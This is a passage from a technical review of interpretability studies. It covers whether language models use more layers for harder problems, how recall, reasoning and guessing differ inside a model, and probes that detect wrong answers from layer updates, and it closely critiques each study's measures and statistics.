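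The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it would not rise if a model's late layers did extra work for a hard step and the model used the result only to predict the next token.

Hu and colleagues compared three datasets, HellaSwag (common sense), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and AIME24 (high-school competition maths). They recorded the layer where the update-state cosine turns positive, the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30 percent. The table gives results for four of their 12 models, in the order HellaSwag / GSM8K / AIME24.

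| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halves | Overlap passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 17 / 16 / 17 | 20 / 1 / 24 | 23 / 23 / 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17 / 20 / 18 | 25 / 25 / 25 | 26 / 26 / 26 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 27 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 40 / 42 | 45 / 45 / 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 43 / 46 / 46 | 60 / 57 / 59 | 61 / 59 / 60 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't adjust their depth to a task's difficulty. They acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable, as the drop to layer 1 in the first row shows. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth than the models they were trained from, so their better reasoning probably comes from writing more tokens.

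In the full results, the cosine changes sign one to four layers later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven models, and at the same layer in the other five. But compared with GSM8K, the sign change on AIME24 comes later in three models and earlier in four. The small shift therefore seems to come from the change from everyday text to maths, since harder maths doesn't consistently produce it.

### Mapping a shallow model onto a deep one

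Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. If so, a deeper model's states should be hard to predict from a shallower model's. The researchers trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48, and measured each map's error as a fraction of the length of the state being predicted.

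Layers at the same relative depth in the two models matched best, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

The experiment covers only one pair of models, and the pattern could have other explanations. Both models start from the current token and end with a prediction of the next one. If each moves gradually from one to the other, layers at the same relative depth should look most alike. New computation can also go undetected when the match is good. A map with an error of 0.2 misses only 4 percent of the state's squared length, but the missing part could determine which token the model predicts.

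Extra layers do seem useful. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper models scored higher, even after they controlled for width.

### Family stories with one-token answers

To control difficulty more tightly, Curth and colleagues used family stories that require the model to combine 2 to 10 relationships and give a one-token answer. They generated 100 test stories for each number of relationships, left out irrelevant facts, and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

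At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token of the story. They recorded the total probability of 14 family words, whether the correct answer ranked first among all tokens, and whether it ranked first among the family words. In every model, the lens gave family words a high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the network onward.

In most of the smaller models, this probability and the accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all stories. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. This is evidence that some larger models need fewer layers to reach a plausible answer when the chain is short.

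In almost all the models, the final layers then lowered the probability of family words and spread probability over more tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning answered up to 50 percent of the 10-hop stories correctly at intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the last layer, where its top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because they did not use the chat format the model was trained on. More generally, they suggest the final layers may make the probabilities better calibrated.

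This late spreading could affect Hu and colleagues' two lens measures, which compare each layer with the final output. If the last layers change the distribution on every problem, these measures can miss a difference in when the answer first appears.

### How information reaches the last token

The logit lens can't show when a model gathers the facts it needs, so Curth and colleagues also used activation patching, restoring states from the original story in one with a changed relationship. Let the gap be the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. Then

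recovery = (gap after patching − gap in the altered story) / (gap in the original story − gap in the altered story)

If the gap is 4 in the original story, −2 in the altered one and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. Recovery falls at the changed word and rises at the last token as the information moves from the first to the second.

In longer stories, recovery at the changed word generally fell at earlier layers. Curth and colleagues conclude that models use more layers to gather information when the chain is longer. However, recovery at the last token also began to rise earlier on average, so the models may have gathered information at earlier layers without using more of them. The conclusion has clearer support in stories with more varied relationships, where information left the changed word earlier but did not begin to reach the last token earlier.

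These tests used at most 30 stories per setting. They included every story in which the change altered the model's answer, whether or not the answers were correct, so they don't necessarily show how a model reaches a correct answer. Longer chains also meant longer texts, and the added length alone might cause a model to start moving information sooner.

### Training on the task

The effect was clearest after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights, with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, in this case only in attention. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths used in training.

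With full fine-tuning, the correct answer became decodable at later layers for longer chains, especially in the larger models. With LoRA, it became decodable at about the same layer for every chain length. But patching showed that both kinds of model used more layers to combine information in longer stories, starting at earlier layers and finishing at later ones. Both also began combining relationships at intermediate words, before the end of the story.

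The fully fine-tuned models lost general language ability in the process. GPT-2 XL's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 14 to more than 1,000 on Wikipedia text, but stayed below 15 with LoRA. Curth and colleagues suggest that the need to model ordinary text limits how many layers a pretrained model can use for a reasoning task.

Full fine-tuning also did worse than LoRA on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. This may be because the fully fine-tuned models had learned to use all their layers on the training stories and had none left for longer chains. The longest stories are an imperfect test of this explanation, because they cover only three generations and may allow shortcuts.

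### Some tokens need more layers than others

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to study how the depth a model uses varies within a task and from token to token. On tasks with fixed answer options, such as MMLU's A, B, C and D, the options reached the top ranks of the predictions within about the first half of the network. Later layers determined which option ranked first.

To check this without the lens, the researchers copied the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into an MMLU question. When they copied it at an early layer of Pythia 6.9B, the model still gave an MMLU answer letter, but when they copied it at later layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative". This shows that the state determines the type of answer by about the middle of the network, but it doesn't show that later layers reason about which option is right. The tuned lens predicted where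 the switch would happen in three of the four models. It failed in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked highly in the middle layers.

When a model recalled a fact whose answer was several tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers. In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of a correct three-token answer reached the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. One-token answers reached it at about layer 15. Gupta and colleagues suggest that choosing the first token is hard because it commits the model to the rest of the answer. When the model recalled a wrong fact, the later tokens still needed fewer layers than the first, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers.

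Words such as "the" reached the top rank at about layer 5 in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it at around layer 20. Part of this difference may arise because the tuned lens tends to predict common words at early layers, and those predictions will be right whenever the model's final prediction happens to be such a word. An early match is therefore weak evidence that the model has already computed its answer.

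A similar pattern appears in models that write long solutions. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to find the first layer at which each token's distribution came close to the final one. In an example from gpt-oss-120B, function words settled in early layers, while answers and the tokens after "+" or "=" settled in late layers. Once the model had written the answer "13", later repetitions of it settled in earlier layers.

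Chen and colleagues also measured the share of tokens that settled in roughly the last 15 percent of layers. Solutions with a higher share tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69 across eight model settings and four benchmarks. The correlation looks stronger than it would for single solutions because it is calculated from the average accuracy of five groups. It isn't evidence that harder problems use more layers. Models get harder problems wrong more often, so if those problems also had more late-settling tokens, the correlation would tend to be negative.

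### Why the studies disagree

Averaging over tokens could hide a real effect. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and only five involve a difficult step. If a harder problem makes those five settle 10 layers later, the average rises by only half a layer. Hu and colleagues' measures vary by several layers between datasets without a consistent pattern, so a rise this small could easily go unnoticed.

But averaging can't be the whole explanation. Curth and colleagues also measured update size and update-state cosine at only the last token of each story. In the pretrained models, update size did not clearly increase with the number of hops, and the results for the cosine were mixed. After fine-tuning, the cosine was much lower for longer chains in almost every model, which suggests that the updates were adding more new content. So the choice of measure affects the result even when difficulty is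 controlled and the answer is a single token.

A problem's difficulty can also show up in how the states at a single layer vary across tokens. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) estimates how many directions the states vary in, three-quarters of the way through the network, as a model writes its solution. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this estimate distinguished the easiest MATH problems from the hardest with an AUROC of 0.96. Longer solutions may vary in more directions just because they contain more tokens. Still, a model's states can differ greatly between easy and hard problems without any change in how many layers it uses.

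Benchmark difficulty labels are another likely source of disagreement. A MATH problem may be hard because it needs an unusual idea or many written steps, neither of which requires more layers per token. Counting hops can also overstate how many layers a question needs. "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" has two hops, but a model could link the tower directly to Paris without first finding France.

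*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such shortcuts in MQuAKE, the dataset Csordás and colleagues used. The researchers copied states from a question into another prompt and read what the model then wrote. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer could first be decoded from the question's last token at layer 10.1 on average for two-hop questions, 4.6 for three-hop questions and 4.2 for four-hop questions. On four-hop questions, the answer could be decoded at an earlier layer than the first intermediate fact, which was read from the token naming the subject. Text decoded from early layers can be noisy, but this order held after the researchers filtered the results. GPT-J showed a less regular trend. If models often recall an answer without working through each link, a flat depth score on MQuAKE is weak evidence of what they do when they have to follow the whole chain.

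Whether a model solves multi-hop questions layer by layer also depends on its training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on random facts, so the models couldn't rely on associations learned elsewhere. With enough examples, they learned to answer questions of up to four hops in one pass. In a four-hop model, the intermediate answers appeared one after another through the layers, and the number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops. On the larger dataset, learning three-hop questions took at least 10 times as many training questions as learning two-hop ones, and four-hop questions took 100 times as many. Ordinary text may contain too few multi-hop examples for models to learn the same method.

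Csordás and colleagues found partly similar results in their own training experiments. Small models they trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps, although they inspected only four examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems raised its average depth, but mostly at the last one or two tokens before the answer. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning may not fundamentally change how a pretrained model uses its layers. Curth and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models changed more, but they were smaller and learned a much narrower task.

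*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) changes which layers a trained model runs. Among the problems a model could solve with some combination of layers, it reports that the share solved only by skipping or repeating layers generally rose with difficulty in most of the models tested. Hard problems might need extra computation that a normal pass doesn't provide. The pattern could also arise because the normal pass fails more often on hard problems, and trying many combinations of layers sometimes produces the right answer by luck.

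### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would apply all these measures to the same set of stories. Every story would have a one-token answer and the same length, so a two-hop story would need enough irrelevant sentences to be as long as a five-hop one. If the differences that Curth and colleagues found disappeared, text length would be the likely cause. If patching still showed an effect but the depth score did not, the disagreement would be at least partly due to the measures.

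Researchers could then have the model write out its reasoning before answering, and compare results at the answer token with averages over all the tokens. If an effect appeared only at the answer token, that would show that averaging can hide it. Repeating the tests on the same model before and after fine-tuning would show how much the results depend on that training.

The stories should also vary the number of facts a question requires independently of whether the model must use them in order. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that depth helps only when the result of one layer changes what the next layer looks up. "Who is the doctor of Ann's teacher?" requires two lookups in sequence. "Do Ann's teacher and Bob's doctor have the same name?" also requires two, but a model could do both at the same layer. If models use depth to follow chains, only the first kind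 of question should need more layers as the number of lookups grows.

Patching could then test whether the model uses the intermediate answer. If Ann's teacher is Carla, researchers could replace the part of the state that represents Carla with the corresponding part for Dan. A model that uses the intermediate answer should then name Dan's doctor, while one that recalled the final answer directly should still name Carla's.

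## Whether recall, reasoning and guessing follow different paths

A model asked to name the doctor of Ann's teacher writes the same name whether it works out the answer or recalls it from training. If the two methods follow different paths through the layers, researchers could use the path to tell which method the model used, and perhaps to spot answers it has made up.

### What counts as recalling, reasoning or guessing

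A model recalls an answer if it reproduces something from its training data that it could not otherwise have produced. It reasons if it computes the answer from intermediate results, so that changing an intermediate result changes the answer. It guesses if it has no information that determines the answer. These categories can overlap. For example, to name the doctor of Ann's teacher, a model may recall two facts and combine them.

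"Guess" has other meanings in this literature. Gupta and colleagues use it for the early layers' best prediction, whether the model goes on to recall, reason or make something up. It can also mean a shortcut, such as continuing an obvious pattern or choosing the most familiar option. Findings about one kind of guess may not apply to another, because a shortcut can give the right answer with high confidence, while an answer given without knowledge is usually wrong.

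Few experiments can check directly whether a model is recalling, reasoning or guessing. Most instead compare groups that are easier to label, such as maths problems and trivia questions, or right and wrong answers.

### Memorised answers that break a rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) taught small models some false answers so they could tell when the models were recalling. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. In 5 percent of these, they replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the true sum in every digit. The model reproduced almost all the false answers and also added new pairs of numbers correctly. It must have memorised the false answers, because addition can't produce them.

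The researchers then applied the logit lens to the problems with false answers, looking at the first digit of the answer. At layer 2, the third of four layers numbered from 0, the lens returned the first digit of the true sum about 50 percent of the time and the first digit of the memorised answer about 10 percent. At layer 3, it returned the true digit about 0 percent of the time and the memorised digit about 100 percent. Always choosing the most common first digit would match the true sum only 22 percent of the time, so the model was computing the sum even when it was about to give a memorised answer.

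The order in which the model learned helps explain this. By step 4,000 of training, it answered nearly all the corrupted problems with their true sums, which it had never seen. It began to learn the false answers only after step 5,000.

In a second task, an eight-layer model learned facts such as "Adam is mentored by Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Some training answers were again false. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the residual stream, the memorised answers became substantially less likely, especially when they removed it at layer 2, even though a model doesn't need to identify the mentor to recall a memorised answer. Correct answers to new questions were affected even more.

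In these models, then, recall and reasoning share their early computation and diverge in later layers. A monitor that checked whether the true sum was decodable at layer 2 could therefore misclassify a recalled answer as a reasoned one.

This may depend on the models having learned the rule before they memorised the exceptions. A large model may memorise the answer to a problem it can't solve, in which case the memory has no correct computation to build on.

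### Benchmark questions the model may have seen

It is much harder to know what a large model has memorised. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose original training data appears to have included questions from the MATH-500 benchmark. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, raised its score even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The researchers suspected that this training made memorised answers easier to retrieve. They labelled questions "leaked" if the model got them wrong before the reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and compared them with "stable" questions, which they assumed the model solved by reasoning.

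They treated depth as time and fitted a smooth function to the layer updates. At each layer, they then calculated

separation = length of (update on leaked questions − update on stable questions)

The separation peaked at layers 18 to 20 of 28. The two groups' updates were closest in length at layer 19, so the updates there differed mainly in direction.

To test whether these layers mattered, Yan and colleagues restored the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on leaked questions fell from 98 to 86 percent on MATH-500 and from 88 to 72 percent on the MinervaMath benchmark. Accuracy on stable questions hardly changed. On LiveMathBench, which they consider uncontaminated, accuracy stayed at 70 percent.

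The layers clearly contribute to what the model gained from reinforcement learning, but it is less clear that the gain consists of recalled answers. A question that changes from wrong to right may be a borderline one that the model sometimes solved before. In the same experiment, the original model answered 78 percent of the leaked MATH-500 questions correctly, even though a question counts as leaked only if that model got it wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers that the model could already retrieve, but borderline difficulty would also explain it.

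They also used a probe at layer 19 to recognise leaked questions. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked questions from MATH-500, none of 30 from AIME 2025 and none of 100 from LiveMathBench. Weakening 50 neurons on the flagged questions reduced accuracy on the leaked set from 100 to 85 percent. A probe that recognised the style of MATH-500 could flag much the same questions, so new questions in that style would be a better control.

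### Memorised text that the model could have predicted

A model can also reproduce training text word for word without having memorised it. For example, it can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" from general knowledge. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied 64-token passages from the training data of three Pythia models. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given the first 32 tokens produced the other 32 exactly. They classed a memorised passage as a guess if the first half largely determined the second, for example through repetition, and as recall otherwise.

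They then trained image-recognition networks to classify passages as guessed, recalled or not memorised from maps of the attention weights at each layer. The lowest F1 score for any class was 89.0 percent, compared with 64.7 percent under an earlier four-class scheme. F1 combines the share of a class's passages that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct. Guesses involved high activity in the lower layers, while recall relied on attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers.

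This is evidence of different attention patterns, but the classifiers did not use layer updates. They may also have recognised features of the text itself. For example, a repetitive passage is likely to count as a guess, and repetition appears as a diagonal line in an attention map. Dentan and colleagues compared 54 classification schemes and adopted the one on which their classifiers performed best, so some of the separation comes from how they chose the categories.

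### Reading uncertainty from decoded predictions

A model that is guessing should be uncertain, and its decoded predictions might show this before the last layer. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024), Brothers, Tien and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL to complete 330 idioms with one word. They used the logit lens to calculate the loss at each layer, treating the word the model eventually chose as correct.

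Wrong completions had a higher loss than correct ones over much of the network. The median loss for the idiom's true last word fell at nearly every layer, even when the model finally chose a different word. This is consistent with iterative inference, and it means a falling loss doesn't show that the model is about to answer correctly.

Their measure separated correct from wrong completions with an AUROC of 0.92, but this figure uses only the last layer, where the measure is the model's confidence in its answer. The average loss there was 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for wrong ones, equivalent to probabilities of about 65 and 15 percent. The result therefore doesn't show that the path through the layers helps to distinguish correct from wrong completions any better than the output alone.

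The prompts also differed in how many words could reasonably follow. Some idioms had only one common word before the gap, so even someone who knew every idiom would be unsure which word came next. Brothers and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't show whether uncertainty comes from an open-ended prompt or from missing knowledge, and that it wouldn't detect a confident wrong answer.

### Right and wrong answers from one prompt

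Researchers can rule out the effect of differences between prompts by sampling several answers to the same prompt. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 continuations from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts, many of which contained a false premise or an invented term. For 27 of the prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were false.

Before the model samples its first token, its states at every layer are the same for all continuations of a prompt, because the input is the same. The path at that point therefore can't reveal whether a particular continuation will be true, but predictions from the states at layer 15 had a correlation of 0.78 with the share of a prompt's continuations that were false.

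The correct and false continuations began to differ after the first sampled token. They differed first in layers 20 to 27, the top of the network, and then in lower layers over the following tokens. The split therefore starts with a random choice of token, and the paths through the layers differ because the model is then processing different text.

Akarlar then used activation patching on eight of the prompts. Copying a state from a false continuation into a correct one produced a false answer most often at layer 20, in 87.5 percent of trials. Copying in the other direction produced a correct answer most often at layer 24, in 33.3 percent of trials. Akarlar concludes that false answers behave like a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

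Base rates could also explain much of this asymmetry. When Akarlar sampled new continuations of these prompts without patching, only 10.4 percent were correct. If a patch only disrupted the continuation, so that the model in effect started again, most of the new answers would still be false. The reported controls can't rule this out, because they all start from false continuations. The evidence that patching can correct an answer is better, since 33.3 percent is about three times the rate without patching, but that figure comes from 24 trials at the best of 28 layers.

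### A single direction for reasoning and recall

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports that Hong and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction in the residual stream can separate prompts that call for reasoning from those that call for memory. A monitor could use such a direction indefinitely if further training did not change it. Nabi tested whether training changes it in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions chosen to have similar lengths. At each layer, Nabi averaged the last-token states for each set of prompts and subtracted the trivia average from the maths average.

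At the best layer, the resulting direction separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Nabi then repeated the analysis on a public version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The groups were still perfectly separable, but along a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 across layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network.

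The old direction might still work, however. Two random directions in this model's 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.03, so the old and new directions are much more similar than chance would explain. If the groups' averages are 40 units apart along the new direction, they are still 18 units apart along the old one. That gap would be enough to separate the groups if the states within each group varied by much less than 18 units along the old direction. Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from.

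More than one direction can also separate the groups perfectly. Nabi trained a probe on the original model and found another direction that separated the groups equally well at its best layer, but its cosine with the difference between the averages was only 0.85 on average. Some of the apparent change after training could therefore come from choosing among several directions that all separate the groups.

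It is also doubtful that the direction represents reasoning. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts separated the two groups of tasks with an AUROC of 0.991. Nabi acknowledges that the groups differ in vocabulary and subject, and claims only that the direction separates them. The states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They show what kind of question the model has read, but the model could still answer a maths problem from memory.

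### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues measure reasoning effort in written solutions thousands of tokens long. Their measure, the deep-thinking ratio, is the share of tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers.

For token t, let p(t,l) be the probabilities that the logit lens gives at layer l, and let p(t,L) be the model's final probabilities. The ratio uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

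D(t,l) = H(average of p(t,l) and p(t,L)) − ½H(p(t,l)) − ½H(p(t,L))

H is entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. In bits, D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. A token's settling depth c(t) is the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far is 0.5 or less:

c(t) = the smallest l for which min(D(t,1), …, D(t,l)) ≤ 0.5

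The full formula is

deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with c(t) ≥ 0.85 × L, rounded up) / (total number of tokens)

In a 36-layer model, a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later.

This definition of settling is loose. Suppose a token's divergences at six successive layers are 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0. The token counts as settled at the second layer, because the running minimum ignores the later rise. Hu's definition requires the top prediction to stay the same from the settling layer onward. The threshold of 0.5 is also easy to meet. If the final layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer meets the threshold if it gives that token a probability of about 30 percent, even if another token is more probable.

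### What the ratio's correlation with accuracy means

Over the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio, 0.605 for self-certainty and 0.594 for shorter length. Self-certainty measures how far the output probabilities are from being equal for every token. Shorter length did badly mainly in one setting, gpt-oss-120B at its low reasoning level, where longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. In the other seven settings, its average correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the deep-thinking ratio.

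Each of these correlations comes from only five points, the average accuracies of five groups of responses. If the groups were evenly spaced and had accuracies of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 percent, the correlation would be 1, even though the ratio would hardly help pick out a correct response. If the ratio and accuracy were unrelated, five points would still produce a correlation of at least 0.88, positive or negative, about 5 percent of the time. Only 12 of the ratio's 32 correlations are that high. The results also vary widely within one model. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the correlation was 0.911 on the maths contest HMMT 2025 but −0.657 on AIME 2024.

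The ratio also depends on length, because its denominator is the total number of tokens. On one problem, gpt-oss-120B gave a wrong answer in 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9 percent, and a correct answer in 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0 percent. The wrong response therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the correct one about 710. If these tokens measure effort, the wrong answer took more than five times as much.

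Raising the reasoning level of gpt-oss-120B lowered the ratio but improved accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes.

The correlation also depends on the distance measure. With gpt-oss-120B at its medium level on AIME 2025, it was 0.869 with Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.698 with KL divergence. Comparing the undecoded states by cosine gave a correlation of only 0.172 on HMMT 2025, compared with 0.895 for the standard version.

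They also used the ratio to choose among answers to the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. They generated 48 responses per problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. With gpt-oss-120B, this method scored 94.7 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 92.7 percent for a vote over all 48. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem on average. On HMMT 2025, both methods scored 80.0 percent. The method also halved the computation, but so would keeping a random half of the responses.

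For this test, the researchers calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens, less than 1 percent of an average response. On AIME 2025, this worked about as well as using the whole response. The ratio from those tokens can't be measuring the effort the model puts into the rest of its solution, because that part hasn't been generated yet.

### Movement between tokens

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose a score called StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), which combines changes across tokens and layers. If h(t,l) is the state of token t after layer l, the two changes are

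token change(t,l) = length of (h(t,l) − h(t−1,l))

layer change(t,l) = length of (h(t,l) − h(t,l−1))

The layer change is the length of the layer update. For each token, the softmax function turns the layer changes into weights:

w(t,l) = e^(layer change(t,l)) / (sum of e^(layer change(t,k)) over all layers k)

StALT is the weighted token change, averaged over the response from the second token onward:

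StALT = average over t of (sum over l of w(t,l) × token change(t,l))

The score therefore mainly measures how far the state moves from one token to the next. Depth only determines how much each layer counts.

Because the weights depend on raw lengths, one layer can easily dominate the score. Suppose a model has two layers with updates of length 10 and 15, and the state moves by 4 between tokens at the first layer and by 20 at the second. The weights are 0.7 and 99.3 percent. The score is 19.9, so the first layer has almost no influence on it, even though that layer's update is two-thirds as long as the second's.

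Something similar seems to happen in real models. Furuya and Tanimura varied the temperature, which divides the layer changes before the softmax. Higher temperatures spread the weight more evenly across layers. For Qwen3 1.7B on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.777 both when the layer with the longest update received all the weight and at ten times the default temperature. It was 0.725 when all layers had equal weight. Most results for the other Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20B were similarly stable. In these models, a single layer probably supplies nearly the whole score at each token. If it is usually the same layer, StALT contains almost no information about the path through the layers.

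The table shows how well StALT separated correct from wrong responses. The second number in each cell is the AUROC from treating shorter responses as more likely to be correct. The first five models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the last two do not.

| Model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro, science and maths | MMLU-Pro, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
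| Qwen3 4B | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.69 |

Furuya and Tanimura interpret the higher scores in reasoning models, and in science and maths, as a sign that StALT detects reasoning. The Qwen3 results fit this interpretation best. But gpt-oss-20B is also a reasoning model, and its AUROC in science and maths was close to chance. In these tests, StALT did better than response length only in Qwen3 models, and not always there.

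Response length doesn't explain the whole result. When the researchers grouped Qwen3 4B's MATH-500 responses by length, StALT still predicted which were correct within each group. This check covered one model and one benchmark, and the groups were fairly broad.

By itself, the average length of the layer change is a poor predictor of whether the Qwen3 models will answer MATH-500 problems correctly. Averaged over all tokens and layers, it had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for the average change between tokens.

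### Changing how much the model has to reason

Furuya and Tanimura also varied how much reasoning Qwen3 4B had to do. On maths problems with whole-number answers, StALT rose when they switched on the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning at length. StALT fell, for both correct and wrong responses, when they included more of a worked solution in the prompt. Fine-tuning the model on solutions to the same problems slightly raised accuracy and lowered StALT, as expected if recall had replaced some of the reasoning.

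Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fit this account less well. Thinking mode lowered StALT there even though it raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that the long responses contain many tokens spent recalling facts, which lower the average. The model fine-tuned on maths solutions also had lower StALT on GPQA, and its accuracy fell. Those solutions gave it no GPQA answers to recall, so a drop in StALT is not specific to recall.

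### Telling the kind of computation from the kind of question

Only the study by Du and colleagues establishes what kind of computation produced an answer. They knew that the rule could not produce the false answers, and they tested whether the model used an intermediate result. The other comparisons rely on labels that may reflect something else, such as a question's subject or difficulty, or whether the answer was correct. Correctness is an especially poor sign of reasoning, because a model can recall a right answer or reason its way to a wrong one.

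Researchers could come closer to isolating the kind of computation in a large model by fine-tuning two copies of it. They would take problems the model can already solve and train each copy on the answers to a different half. Each problem would then be memorised in one copy and new to the other, and both copies should answer it correctly. If the paths for memorised and new problems still differed when averaged over both halves, the difference could not come from subject, difficulty or correctness. The same design would work for guesses if each copy learned a different half of a set of invented facts, because only one copy would have been taught the answer to each question.

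## Detecting wrong answers from layer updates

A detector can flag a wrong answer using any internal pattern that is more common when answers are wrong. It doesn't have to establish whether the model recalled the answer, reasoned its way to it or guessed. Researchers have built several such detectors from layer updates, often to catch hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the source text.

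Researchers test these detectors in two ways. In some tests, the model reads a question with a supplied answer, and the detector rates the answer or selects the best of several. In others, the model writes its own answer and the detector is used to predict whether that answer is wrong, as a monitor would be in real use. A detector can do well on supplied answers and still miss the model's own mistakes.

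### Comparing an update with the attention pattern

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, measure whether each update points towards the states of the tokens that attention weights most heavily. For one token at one layer, they first average the attention scores over all heads and turn them into weights that add up to one. They then calculate how well the update aligns with the state of each token in the context:

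alignment with token j = (update · state of token j) / length of the current token's state

The softmax function turns these alignments into a second set of weights. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, calculated over the 20 tokens with the most attention. If attention gives two tokens weights of 90 and 10 percent, the score is 0 when the update's weights are the same and 0.53 when they are 10 and 90 percent.

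Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network added knowledge stored in the model. This interpretation is doubtful, because an attention head transforms the states it reads before it writes to the stream. If a head reads the state (1, 0) and writes (0, 1), attention has supplied the whole update, yet the update doesn't align with that state at all. The score could still help detect wrong answers even if it doesn't show which part of the layer produced the update.

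On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the highest AUROC from a single layer's score was 0.769, at layer 11 of Qwen2.5 7B. The best layers of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B reached 0.745 and 0.731. The full ICR Probe averages each layer's score over the answer's tokens and feeds these averages into a neural network with just under 16,000 parameters.

The table compares the ICR Probe's AUROC with that of SAPLMA, a static probe with about 110,000 parameters that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. Each cell lists the ICR Probe's result first.

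| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.844 / 0.810 | 0.814 / 0.718 | 0.841 / 0.819 | 0.800 / 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.800 / 0.780 | 0.746 / 0.693 | 0.792 / 0.775 | 0.768 / 0.823 |
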